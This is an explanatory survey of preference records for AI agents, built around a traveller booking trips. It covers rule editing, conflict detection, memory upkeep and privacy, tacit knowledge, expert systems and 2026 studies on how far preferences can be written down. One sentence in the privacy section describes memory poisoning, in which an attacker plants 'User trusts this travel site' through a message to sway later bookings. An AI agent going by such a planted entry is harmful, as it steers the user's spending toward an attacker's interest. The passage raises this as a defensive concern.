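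| Measure | Read only | Edited by hand | Edited with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the AI's original kind of data (%) | 78.9 | 59.8 | 69.9 |
| Accuracy on the guideline's kind of data (%) | 49.5 | 71.4 | 75.7 |
| Edits separating the final rules from the guideline | 13.7 | 3.1 | 6.6 |
| Editing steps by the user | – | 14.1 | 9.0 |
| Editing time (minutes) | – | 7.2 | 3.4 |

Editing by hand kept the rules closest to the guideline but made the AI much less accurate on its original training data. Editing with the AI recovered about half of that loss and took less than half the time, but left the rules somewhat further from the guideline. The differences in accuracy on the guideline's data were large, but the interface's overall effect on that measure wasn't statistically significant.

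Both editing groups also predicted the AI's decisions better than the group that could only read the rules. In the heart disease task, the editing groups were right 89% and 84% of the time before seeing the rules again, compared with 61% for the read-only group. One participant said, "I know the rule well because I created it." These participants did agree with the AI, but the rules they agreed on could still be wrong. In a smaller, earlier study, most participants preferred rules that made sense to them over more accurate ones. Whether agreement helps depends on whether the person's knowledge applies to the cases the AI will handle.

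In the traveller's case, a tree would force her to put her rules in order, because each trip follows one path to one answer. She might add the test "Does the direct flight cost over €80 more than the cheapest?" For Athens the difference is €120, so the agent would book the flight with a stop. But if she asked the AI to adjust the limit using her past trips, it would learn from bookings she made when her employer was more generous. If she used to pay up to €150 extra for a direct flight, the adjusted rule would book the direct flight to Athens, which the budget cut was meant to prevent. She could avoid this by locking the limit at €80, if she realised that the data were out of date.

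### Checking a new rule against the old ones

Most people keep their rules in a plain list, without having to rank them. Programmers write such lists for coding agents in files like Claude Code's CLAUDE.md. In 2025, the tool's quick command for adding a memory put the new line at the end of the file. The traveller's list would contain both rules, and the agent would choose between them by its own default.

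*Semantic Commit* (Vaithilingam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that looks for such contradictions when the user adds something. It first maps the people, things and ideas that the items mention and how these connect. When a new item arrives, the tool uses the map to find related ones, and a language model sorts them into direct conflicts (red), ambiguous ones (pink) and those that don't conflict. The user can ask the tool only to find conflicts or to suggest changes as well, and can then edit, reject or delete each suggestion.

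The conflicts aren't always obvious from the wording. In one example, a student tells an investment assistant about a growing interest in cryptocurrency, and the tool flags an earlier note that the student admires Warren Buffett. Buffett has called cryptocurrency "rat poison squared", but the list doesn't include that. In another, a game designer moves a story from Mars to Venus, and the tool detects that the sandstorms no longer fit.

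For the traveller, the tool would probably mark "Always book direct flights" in red. It might also mark "Arrive the evening before a morning event" in pink, since that rule means paying for a hotel. It could suggest "Book a direct flight if it is also the cheapest" as a rewrite. She would then have to decide what the new rule means for each item, and the tool can't determine whether €120 is a fair price for avoiding a stop.

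People in early tests considered a missed conflict catastrophic and a false alarm easy to skim past, so the designers tuned the tool to flag possible conflicts liberally. On four lists of 30 to 65 items, it found 1.6 times as many real conflicts as a model given the whole list. It also raised more false alarms, and its precision was lower by the same factor.

Twelve people then used the tool and ChatGPT's Canvas editor to add new information to lists of 30 items. Half of them always looked for conflicts before changing anything. Canvas missed every conflict in 18 cases, and in nine of those the participant accepted the result without checking further. With the new tool, five participants still skipped parts of the list that it hadn't flagged. Participants felt more in control with the new tool and made more edits, but Vaithilingam and colleagues didn't score the finished lists. The study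 therefore shows more engagement and probably fewer missed conflicts, but it doesn't directly show that the lists were better. The tool ran on GPT-4o, and a newer model might find more conflicts with either interface.

Finding a conflict doesn't explain why the two rules disagree. *Rationalize* (Dasgupta, Battula and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared reasoning space where the person and the AI both set out their reasoning using eight elements from a theory of critical thinking: purpose, question, information, concepts, assumptions, inferences, implications and point of view. The elements that matter most depend on the task. Someone exploring a new subject with the AI as a guide mostly needs to settle purposes and questions, while someone judging a result needs to see its implications and whose point of view it reflects. Users can also criticize a specific element, for example by writing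 "this assumption is wrong", where most systems offer only a thumbs-down.

The framework is for data analysis, but it also fits the flights example. The rule about direct flights assumes that her employer will pay for convenience. When she sees that assumption written out, she can say it no longer holds for work trips, but that she still wants direct flights for holidays she pays for herself. The rules then no longer contradict each other, because each covers a different kind of trip. A list that stores only "book the cheapest fare" would put her on a connecting flight for her own holiday.

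Dasgupta and colleagues present the idea without a working system or a user study. A person would need longer to write eight elements for every rule than to book the flights, and a model may describe assumptions that did not affect its choice. For most rules, a short reason would give much of the benefit.

### Upkeep, privacy and age

Someone has to maintain a record, and many people don't. Of the twelve people who tested Semantic Commit, eight had used AI tools with saved memories, and only four of those eight actively managed their memories. All twelve used AI tools at least weekly, so less regular users may do even less. Checking for conflicts also takes time, and tasks took an average of 5 minutes 41 seconds with Semantic Commit, compared with 4 minutes 7 seconds with Canvas. Participants didn't report a higher workload, but some found the confirmation steps excessive when there were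 few conflicts.

An agent could save this effort by waiting until a conflict affects a decision. On a route where the direct flight is also the cheapest, the traveller's two rules lead to the same flight, and a question would waste her time. On the Athens route, they lead to fares €120 apart, so a €3 question is worth asking. By then, though, she may have forgotten why she added either rule, and an agent that misses the conflict will choose without telling her. Checking when she adds the rule makes sense for payments and other actions that are hard to undo, such as those an interaction contract would cover.

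Privacy limits how much a system can maintain the record by watching the user. Before adding anything, the system built by Shaikh and colleagues checks whether the user would expect it to be in the record, and it is meant to block things like bank passwords. Participants in the email study still flagged 7 of 180 statements as privacy violations. Some named friends, who had never agreed to appear in anyone's record. Three came from one participant, who said the system had based a statement about their interests on a phishing email. An attacker could deliberately plant a statement such as "User trusts this travel site" through a message, which could influence bookings for months.

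The researchers recommend keeping the record on the user's own computer. In their studies, the models ran on servers the team controlled, and one participant would never have installed the system without knowing and trusting the team. Two others sometimes forgot that it was running. But users also have a strong reason to share data, because the assistant improves as it sees more. Some participants began thinking of further data to give it despite their earlier worries.

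Anthropic takes a more cautious approach with Claude. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains that memory is on by default for personal plans, but saving sensitive topics is off by default. Claude never saves some information, such as government ID numbers and immigration status. Health counts as a sensitive topic, so the traveller's bad back may stay out of the record unless she changes the setting. If Claude remembers only that she likes aisle seats, it might treat this as a mild preference and put her in a middle seat to save €15.

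Old entries are a further problem, and a system can get this wrong in either direction. Shaikh and colleagues reduce a statement's relevance as it ages by multiplying it by

$$\gamma = e^{-2\alpha t}$$

where $t$ is its age in days and $\alpha$ is the score that the model gave for how quickly it goes out of date. The paper's examples are inconsistent about which end of the scale means slow ageing, but in the formula a low $\alpha$ does. If the scores run from 0.1 to 1, even the slowest-ageing statement keeps only 25% of its relevance after a week and 0.25% after a month. Unless new evidence refreshes it or the search ignores age, a preference as durable as those in *PRISM-X* would disappear from use long before the person changed their mind. A plain list has the opposite fault, since a rule stays in force until someone removes it.

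Storing the reason with each rule would help more than ageing every rule at a fixed rate. Shaikh and colleagues already attach the supporting observations to every statement, and Vaithilingam and colleagues suggest that some items should have a time limit. If the traveller's list had included "Book direct flights while my employer pays for them", the agent would have known from the budget email which rule to review.

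## How much of what people know can be put into words?

"Book direct flights while my employer pays for them" is a useful entry in the traveller's record because she can state both the rule and the reason. She might find it much harder to say why one of two hotels with the same price and rating feels right for a conference and the other doesn't. The more her wishes are like this, the more a written record will miss, even if she maintains it carefully.

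### Knowing without being able to tell

The classic argument that people can't state everything they know comes from Michael Polanyi. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts with the example of a cyclist, who knows how to keep her balance but can't say how she does it. She may even have a completely wrong theory of how she balances and still be able to ride.

Polanyi explains that the cyclist attends to the ride as a whole and relies on many small muscular movements without attending to them, knowing them only through what they contribute to the ride. If she concentrates on them, she rides worse, just as a batter who looks at the bat misses the ball. Similarly, if someone says "table" twenty times while listening closely to the sound, the word loses its meaning. So a question can make a person worse at using her tacit knowledge, at least for a while, by drawing her attention to the parts,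 as well as failing to bring that knowledge out. Polanyi did think that studying the parts could deepen a skill if the person then put them back together.

People can also recognise things they can't fully describe. Any description of a friend's face also fits millions of other people, yet we pick out the friend at a glance. Polanyi describes how the British police used a file of 550 slides showing different eyes, lips and chins. A witness chose the closest match for each feature, and the police assembled a likeness, which served only as one clue among others. Even a photograph may not be enough. When investigators showed the spy Klaus Fuchs pictures of a suspected accomplice named Gold, he hesitated, and he recognised Gold only when he saw a film of him walking about.

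Polanyi argued that even seeing a problem requires a tacit sense of what would solve it. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, replied that nothing tacit is necessary, because a problem is well posed once there is a test that recognises a solution and a generator that produces candidates (recounted in Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026, *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*). When an agent shows the traveller hotels until she says yes, the agent is the generator and she is the test, and nobody has to write the test down. Chuma and colleagues object that this only moves the tacit knowledge into the test. That may not matter for one booking, but it means she has to be there for every booking.

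### Secrets, bodies and communities

People can fail to say what they know for different reasons. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins separates relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge. He began by studying how scientists in the early 1970s learned to build a new kind of laser, a process he compared to learning a language.

Relational tacit knowledge could be put into words but happens not to be. Someone may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what the other person needs to know, which Collins calls "mismatched saliences". Our traveller doesn't mention her bad back because she doesn't realise it matters for the booking. A question or a checklist can bring this out. The undocumented conventions that PRAXIS taught to a coding agent are another example of relational tacit knowledge.

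Somatic tacit knowledge is what a person's body can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collins thinks science can in principle make it explicit, but a correct equation for balance won't help a beginner stay upright. The traveller can't explain which seats will hurt her. An engineer could measure pressure and posture, but an agent could more easily note which past flights left her in pain. An interface can therefore capture some of this knowledge through measurements and examples, but seldom by asking questions.

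Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people pick it up by taking part in its life. Collins says it can't be made explicit "as far as we can foresee", though he allows that some future genius may explain it. In his example of a master baker, machines can take over much of the baking, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable. Likewise, a martial artist could win by hitting the opponent with a baseball bat, but it would not be an acceptable move. The traveller relies on this kind of knowledge to judge which hotel is suitable for meeting a client. Her agent can store her past choices, but any rule it derives from them may fail when the standard for a suitable hotel changes.

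These kinds of knowledge usually occur together, and they feel the same to the person who has them. If the traveller says "I don't know, it just feels wrong", she might be reacting to a shared sense of what is proper, or to a fact she hasn't thought to mention, such as the walk from the station. An agent can't tell which from her answer. Relational knowledge, such as an unmentioned fact, is the easiest to recover, so it makes sense for the agent to look for that first. According to Collins, much of what the laser builders knew was relational, even though outsiders could learn it only by spending time with them.

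### When engineers asked experts for their rules

Software engineers ran into the problem of putting knowledge into words on a large scale with expert systems, programs that perform a specialist's task using knowledge taken from specialists, often as explicit rules. Mycin, a well-known example, diagnosed illnesses and recommended treatment. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) describes Mycin's class of program as sharply focused on a single task. Such programs mostly used ready-made tactics, without reasoning from first principles, and the written knowledge often left out the limits on when it applied.

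Expert systems had successes, and Tom Gruber's *Knowledge Acquisition* mentions diagnosing infectious diseases and configuring complicated equipment. But they did not come to dominate business computing, mainly because it was hard to build programs that captured and acted on what experts knew, a problem researchers called the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Companies preferred relational databases, which are tables of facts and much easier to build and maintain. So expert systems were held back by the difficulty of maintaining them as well as by experts' inability to explain what they knew.

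The bottleneck was worse in some subjects than in others. *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems* reports an informal experiment in which 18 general practitioners spent a weekend writing down how they diagnose four routine but non-trivial conditions. Once they concentrated on explicit rules, they could agree on drafts. This suggests that some professional know-how is unwritten mostly because nobody has set aside the time, although agreement on a draft doesn't show that the rules would diagnose patients correctly. Expertise in chess is much harder to write down. *Learning Linear Causal Models* calls it "notoriously inarticulable" and notes that every serious computer chess project had human advisers, yet no good program relied mainly on their rules.

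In *Expert Systems Without Computers*, Doyle (1984) proposed training people instead of programs, through an "articulate apprenticeship" that did not depend on computers, partly because engineers qualified to build expert systems were scarce.

Language models can apply loosely worded criteria that Mycin could not have used, and they can read thousands of examples of what experts did and try to describe the pattern. Two studies from 2026 test the limits of these abilities.

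### Three models of the same preferences

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of people's shared preference can be written down. Its dataset, released that October, contains 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgements of them. The judgements all come from outside the study. They record, for example, whether programmers accepted a change to their code, whether a conference accepted a paper, or how many people upvoted a joke on Reddit. About 16 million are individual decisions, reviews and votes, and the rest are recorded only as totals of votes and other reactions. The researchers used this data to build 42 prediction tasks in seven fields: mathematics, coding, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour.

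They think of a preference for a text $X$ as a sum:

$$P(X) = V(X) + A(X) + T(X) + \epsilon(X)$$

$V$ is the part that a program can check, $A$ is the part that people can describe in words, $T$ is the part that people share but can't describe in words, and $\epsilon$ is noise and purely personal taste. The parts were estimated by training three models on the same data.

The program-only model uses only the results of checks that a computer can run, such as whether a code change breaks a test that used to pass. The written-criteria model uses those results plus scores on criteria written in plain English. For stories, one criterion is that every sentence reads smoothly aloud. A language model scores each text on each criterion, and the written-criteria model learns how much weight to give each score. The full model uses the text itself along with the scores, and learns from the outcomes.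 It can use any pattern it finds, whether or not anyone could describe it. The articulability gap is the part of a predictable human preference that the full model captures and the written criteria do not.

Some of the criteria came from existing rubrics and professional guidance. Language models generated others from texts and their outcomes. No expert wrote criteria for the study.

### How much of the preference for a story is sayable?

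The researchers score each model by its AUC ("area under the curve"). For stories, this is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen popular story above a randomly chosen unpopular one. A coin toss scores .5 and a perfect model scores 1. Only the part above .5 reflects real predictive power, so the articulated share is

$$\text{articulated share} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{written}} - 0.5}{\text{AUC}_{\text{full}} - 0.5}$$

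For upvotes on a Reddit forum where people write stories from prompts, the written-criteria model scored .665 and the full model .792:

$$\frac{0.665 - 0.5}{0.792 - 0.5} = \frac{0.165}{0.292} \approx 57\%$$

The articulability gap is the other 43%. Some of that gap may have nothing to do with quality, because the full model can pick up any cue that happens to go with upvotes. The researchers listed 70 suspicious cues for this task, such as the number of blank lines and the amount of dialogue punctuation, and statistically removed their influence from the full model's score. It fell to .737, which changes the calculation:

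$$\frac{0.665 - 0.5}{0.737 - 0.5} = \frac{0.165}{0.237} \approx 70\%$$

The paper's main text gives the lower score as .73, which would make the share 72%. The correction is harsh because longer stories can also be better, so removing the influence of length removes some of the quality too. Deciding which cues are spurious also takes judgement, since short, broken paragraphs might be an accident of Reddit's formatting or part of a writer's voice. So written criteria probably capture about 57% to 72% of what is predictable about these votes.

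The table gives one task from each field. The shares follow from the paper's scores and include no correction of this last kind.

| Task | Programs only | With written criteria | Full model | Articulated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding: change accepted on GitHub | .550 | .638 | .692 | 72% |
| Mathematics: votes for an answer | .575 | .640 | .688 | 74% |
| Law: agency responds to a public comment | .711 | .791 | .832 | 88% |
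| Academia: citations to a paper | .695 | .724 | .888 | 58% |
| Journalism: most-read BBC articles | .672 | .778 | .823 | 86% |
| Fiction: upvotes for a story | .609 | .665 | .792 | 57% |
| Humour: upvotes for a joke | .634 | .721 | .760 | 85% |

The researchers report that people can put into words at least 85% of the shared preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and 61% to 85% in humour, fiction and peer review. Individual tasks vary considerably within a field, as the GitHub row shows. The gaps in coding and mathematics are notable because developers often train models in those fields on automatic checks alone. In mathematics, checks of correctness hardly predicted which answer a questioner would accept, and written criteria such as "airtight steps, no hidden assumptions" predicted it better.

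Written criteria accounted for about 85% of the predictable part of preferences for jokes. This surprised the researchers, who had expected humour to be among the hardest fields to articulate. However, programs could check only about a third of what the criteria expressed, the lowest proportion in any field. The two strongest criteria were whether people would share the joke and whether it misleads the listener before a reveal.

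The criterion "People would share this" names a judgement without saying how to make it. The language model could apply it only because it had already learned a great deal about what people find funny. An expert system from the 1980s could not have used it. Spangher and colleagues therefore say that articulability depends on who is judging. Polanyi made a similar point about teaching, that the pupil has to supply whatever the instructions leave out.

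### More judges, larger gaps

How much could be put into words depended on the type of judgement as well as the field. Choices by a few experts, such as prizes, were the easiest to put into words, and votes by a crowd were the hardest. Within academia, written criteria captured 64% of the predictable signal for special recognition, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. Across 28 tasks, the gap between written criteria and the full predictable signal tended to be larger when more people took part in a decision, with a correlation of .46.

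Collins's account of collective tacit knowledge would predict this, since the standard belongs to a group and no member has to state it. Editors and prize juries may also favour reasons they can defend to others. But crowd votes involve more people than jury decisions and also reflect attention and timing, and 28 tasks are too few to separate these explanations.

We can learn little about one person's taste from this result, because the study combines individual taste and noise in a single term. Nobody has measured what fraction of her hotel preferences a single traveller could write down.

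### Is the gap really tacit knowledge?

Spangher and colleagues say they have not shown this. The gap is the part of what a trained model learned from the outcomes that written criteria did not reproduce. They support the link to tacit knowledge only by ruling out other explanations.

One rival explanation is that the researchers missed some good criteria. They estimated how many with capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't seen yet. The search kept finding new criteria, but they helped less and less. For stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the score from .607 to .665, and the curve was levelling off at about .668. To close the gap, a single missing criterion would have to raise the score at least 22 times as much as the best round of the search did. The evidence against this explanation is much weaker elsewhere. For upvotes on jokes,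 a missing criterion would only have to help about as much as the best round. In four other tasks, including the most-read BBC articles, undiscovered criteria could account for the whole gap, so the researchers don't count those gaps as tacit.

A better language model might also apply the criteria better. The researchers estimate that an ideal judge would add at most .031 to the score. Combining seven judges on two tasks added about .005. Those seven were open models with 70 billion parameters or fewer, so the estimate for an ideal judge is an extrapolation.

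The most serious difficulty is the correction for spurious cues. When the researchers applied it to 13 tasks, the full model still outperformed the written criteria on only three: stories, citations and one legal task where the margin is within the noise. They say the correction is too severe for the other ten results to count against a gap. That is reasonable, but it leaves stories and citations as the strongest evidence. The citation test covered only 478 papers, and citations are a poor measure of quality because they partly reflect attention.

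Two people also read texts that scored high with the full model but low on the written criteria. Many of these texts were clearly written, ended with a twist or had a novel idea. The readers could name these qualities but often struggled to describe them further.

### What happens when written criteria do the choosing

The gap also affects which texts the models pick. In groups of human-written texts from which people had chosen a favourite, the full model picked that favourite more often than the written-criteria model in 13 of 16 tasks. The difference was 17 percentage points for citations and 6 for stories. When the two models disagreed, the full model picked the favourite 4.4 times as often as the written-criteria model for citations, and 1.5 times as often for stories.

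The researchers then tested texts written by AI. For each prompt, they mixed human responses with 18 responses that three language models had written under six sets of instructions. The full model and the written-criteria model each ranked the whole pool. On average, the full model's top-ranked response was at the 70th percentile of the written-criteria ranking, while the written-criteria model's top-ranked response was at only the 60th percentile of the full model's ranking. Choosing by the full model therefore preserved more of what the criteria reward than choosing by the criteria preserved of everything else.

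One prompt was about a necromancer who uses their powers for an unusual purpose. The response ranked highest by the criteria was a scene between a master and an apprentice. Half of it was dialogue, and it had perfect scores for rising tension and payoff and zero for voice. The full model's top choice was a first-person account with no dialogue, which scored zero for rising tension and payoff and had a perfect score for voice. Each top choice came about tenth out of 22 in the other ranking.

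Spangher and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. They argue that stressing written criteria loses preferences that nobody wrote down. The evidence is suggestive but limited. No people judged the AI-written texts, so both rankings could be wrong, and the researchers didn't train a model on either set of preferences to see what it would produce. Part of the asymmetry also follows from the design, because the full model receives the criteria scores, while the written-criteria model has no access to what the full model has learned.

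The worry also applies to a user's list of preferences. If the traveller lists price, distance and rating, an agent that searches thousands of hotels for the best combined score may find one that is excellent on all three but unpleasant in some way she never thought to mention. A weaker search that returned an ordinary hotel would be less likely to have this problem.

### When a model describes the experts

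The Stanford figures concern criteria that software collected or proposed, so they don't show how well experts describe their own knowledge. Experts' difficulty in doing this held back expert systems. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' explanations of expert knowledge with experts' own in mathematics tutoring.

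One study used 700 real conversations in which a child in first through fifth grade made a mistake. In one conversation, a tutor explained that Mike had four cookies and ate three, and the pupil said Mike had ten left. The tutor, a novice, praised the attempt and moved on. An expert, asked later how to respond, suggested drawing four cookies and erasing three.

An earlier research team had interviewed four expert tutors and turned their accounts into a three-step guide: work out the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. Cho and colleagues compared this guide with three written by GPT-4o, which they asked to extract the experts' thinking. GPT-4o wrote the first without any conversations to learn from, the second using 320 conversations with both novice and expert replies, and the third using the same conversations but with a requirement of exactly three steps.

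In the first study, GPT-4o used each guide to reply to 122 new mistakes. It then graded the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, for caring and for sounding human. With the guide drawn from conversations, its replies scored 0.25 points higher than with the experts' own guide, 0.72 higher than with no guide and 0.68 higher than the experts' actual replies. Forcing the guide into three steps lowered the score slightly.

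In the second study, 456 people with no experience tutoring mathematics each replied to five mistakes, some after studying a guide and some without one. The table shows how far their replies fell short of an expert's on the same mistakes, averaged over usefulness and caring.

| Guide | Shortfall against experts (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Experts' own account | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o without conversations | 0.48 |
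| GPT-4o with conversations, three steps | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o with conversations, any structure | −0.09 |

The last group did about as well as the experts and significantly better than every other group. Most of its advantage over people with the experts' guide was in caring, and the two groups didn't differ significantly in usefulness. GPT-4o's guide had tutors begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort and end with encouragement, while the experts' guide listed encouragement as one of many options. About 60% of the last group's replies opened with something like "Good try". GPT-4o had identified a habit that the experts either took for granted or mentioned without stressing. This looks like Collins's relational knowledge, which can be put into words once someone sees the need.

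Other results support a narrower claim than the one in the title. In the first study, GPT-4o's replies scored about as well overall when it followed generic advice from a college's training page on how to correct students positively as when it followed the guide from conversations, although the guide made the replies more useful. The experts' guide also may not contain the best advice they could have given, since researchers condensed four interviews into a menu of options. The studies show that GPT-4o's description was more helpful to follow, but not that it describes how experts think.

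The scores hold up fairly well. Eight experienced tutors rated a sample of 40 replies, and their ranking correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.71 overall, though only 0.54 for usefulness. Results were similar when a Grok model did the grading and when Claude models from 2025 did everything. With an older and weaker model, Claude 3 Haiku, the experts' guide did better. Nobody measured whether pupils learned more.

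The two 2026 papers are compatible. Cho and colleagues found that experts left out things that someone could have said about them. Spangher and colleagues found that a trained model can learn more than written criteria convey, even when the criteria include ones that models proposed from examples. So a system that watches what people do can often write a better description than they would, but the description will still be incomplete.

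### Examples in place of rules

When a description falls short, a person can supply examples, as in the mechanisms that let users recognise an answer, but the learner must still work out what matters about them. When GPT-4o learned from only one to three tutoring conversations, replies based on its guides were uneven, below or close to the experts' level. With many more conversations, the replies became consistently better than the experts', until adding more brought no further improvement.

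The traveller takes a few trips a year, so she can't supply examples on the scale of the Stanford data, which contained 96,080 stories for the one task of predicting upvotes. An agent can make up for some of this with what its model has already learned about other people, but it then risks assuming she is typical. She can also replace many examples with a few words, such as "I have a bad back" to explain why she chose an aisle seat on ten flights.

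### Demonstrations and the reasons behind them

Polanyi noted that medical students learn symptoms from textbooks but can't use that knowledge until they have practised at the bedside under a teacher's guidance. A user can teach an agent in a similar way by doing the task while it watches, for example by taking over the browser and booking one trip herself.

Yuan (2026), in *Modelling Expert Cognition Beyond Behaviour*, argues that demonstrations show what an expert does but not how the expert interprets the situation. Two experts can act alike for different reasons, and their choices will diverge when circumstances change. Yuan offers a theory of expert judgement without any data, but the traveller's case illustrates the problem. If she picks an aisle seat near the front, the agent can't tell whether she cares about her back or about getting off quickly. Concern for her back should affect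 her next train journey too, but wanting to get off quickly may not. The agent could find out by asking her one question after the demonstration, which she can probably answer because this part of her knowledge isn't tacit.

### Choosing among options

Fuchs's failure with the photographs suggests that people recognise things better in a form close to the one they know. A hotel's star rating and distance from the venue are like the slides of eyes and chins. Photographs of the lobby, the route from the station and the view from the room are closer to the film, but they won't help if the hotel she would have liked isn't on the list.

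Asking people to explain their choices may also change what they choose. Spangher and colleagues cite older research suggesting that people who know someone is watching tend to give the preferences they can put into words. The researchers prefer to learn from choices people have already made for their own purposes. An agent could let the traveller pick a hotel first and ask for a reason only if a later decision depends on it.

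### Leaving the judgement to people

Spangher and colleagues think that instructions and written criteria probably suffice for tasks where the gap is small. Where the gap is large and training can't close it, they suggest leaving the decision to people, though they call this advice speculative. People need not take over the whole task. For example, an agent can rule out hotels that are full, too expensive or too far away, and let the traveller choose among the rest.

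Leaving a decision to people doesn't guarantee consistency. Spangher and colleagues cite research in which food-safety inspectors applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. More rules didn't reduce the disagreement, but having inspectors review one another's work did. When several people share a task, an interface that shows them each other's decisions on the same case may therefore help more than a longer rulebook.

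For some tasks, a good imitation would not be enough. Collins and a co-author gave the example of writing a genuine love letter, which no fixed rule can cover because people keep changing what counts as one. It also matters who wrote the letter. An agent that had learned a couple's whole correspondence might produce a convincing letter, but the recipient would want to know what the sender had to say.
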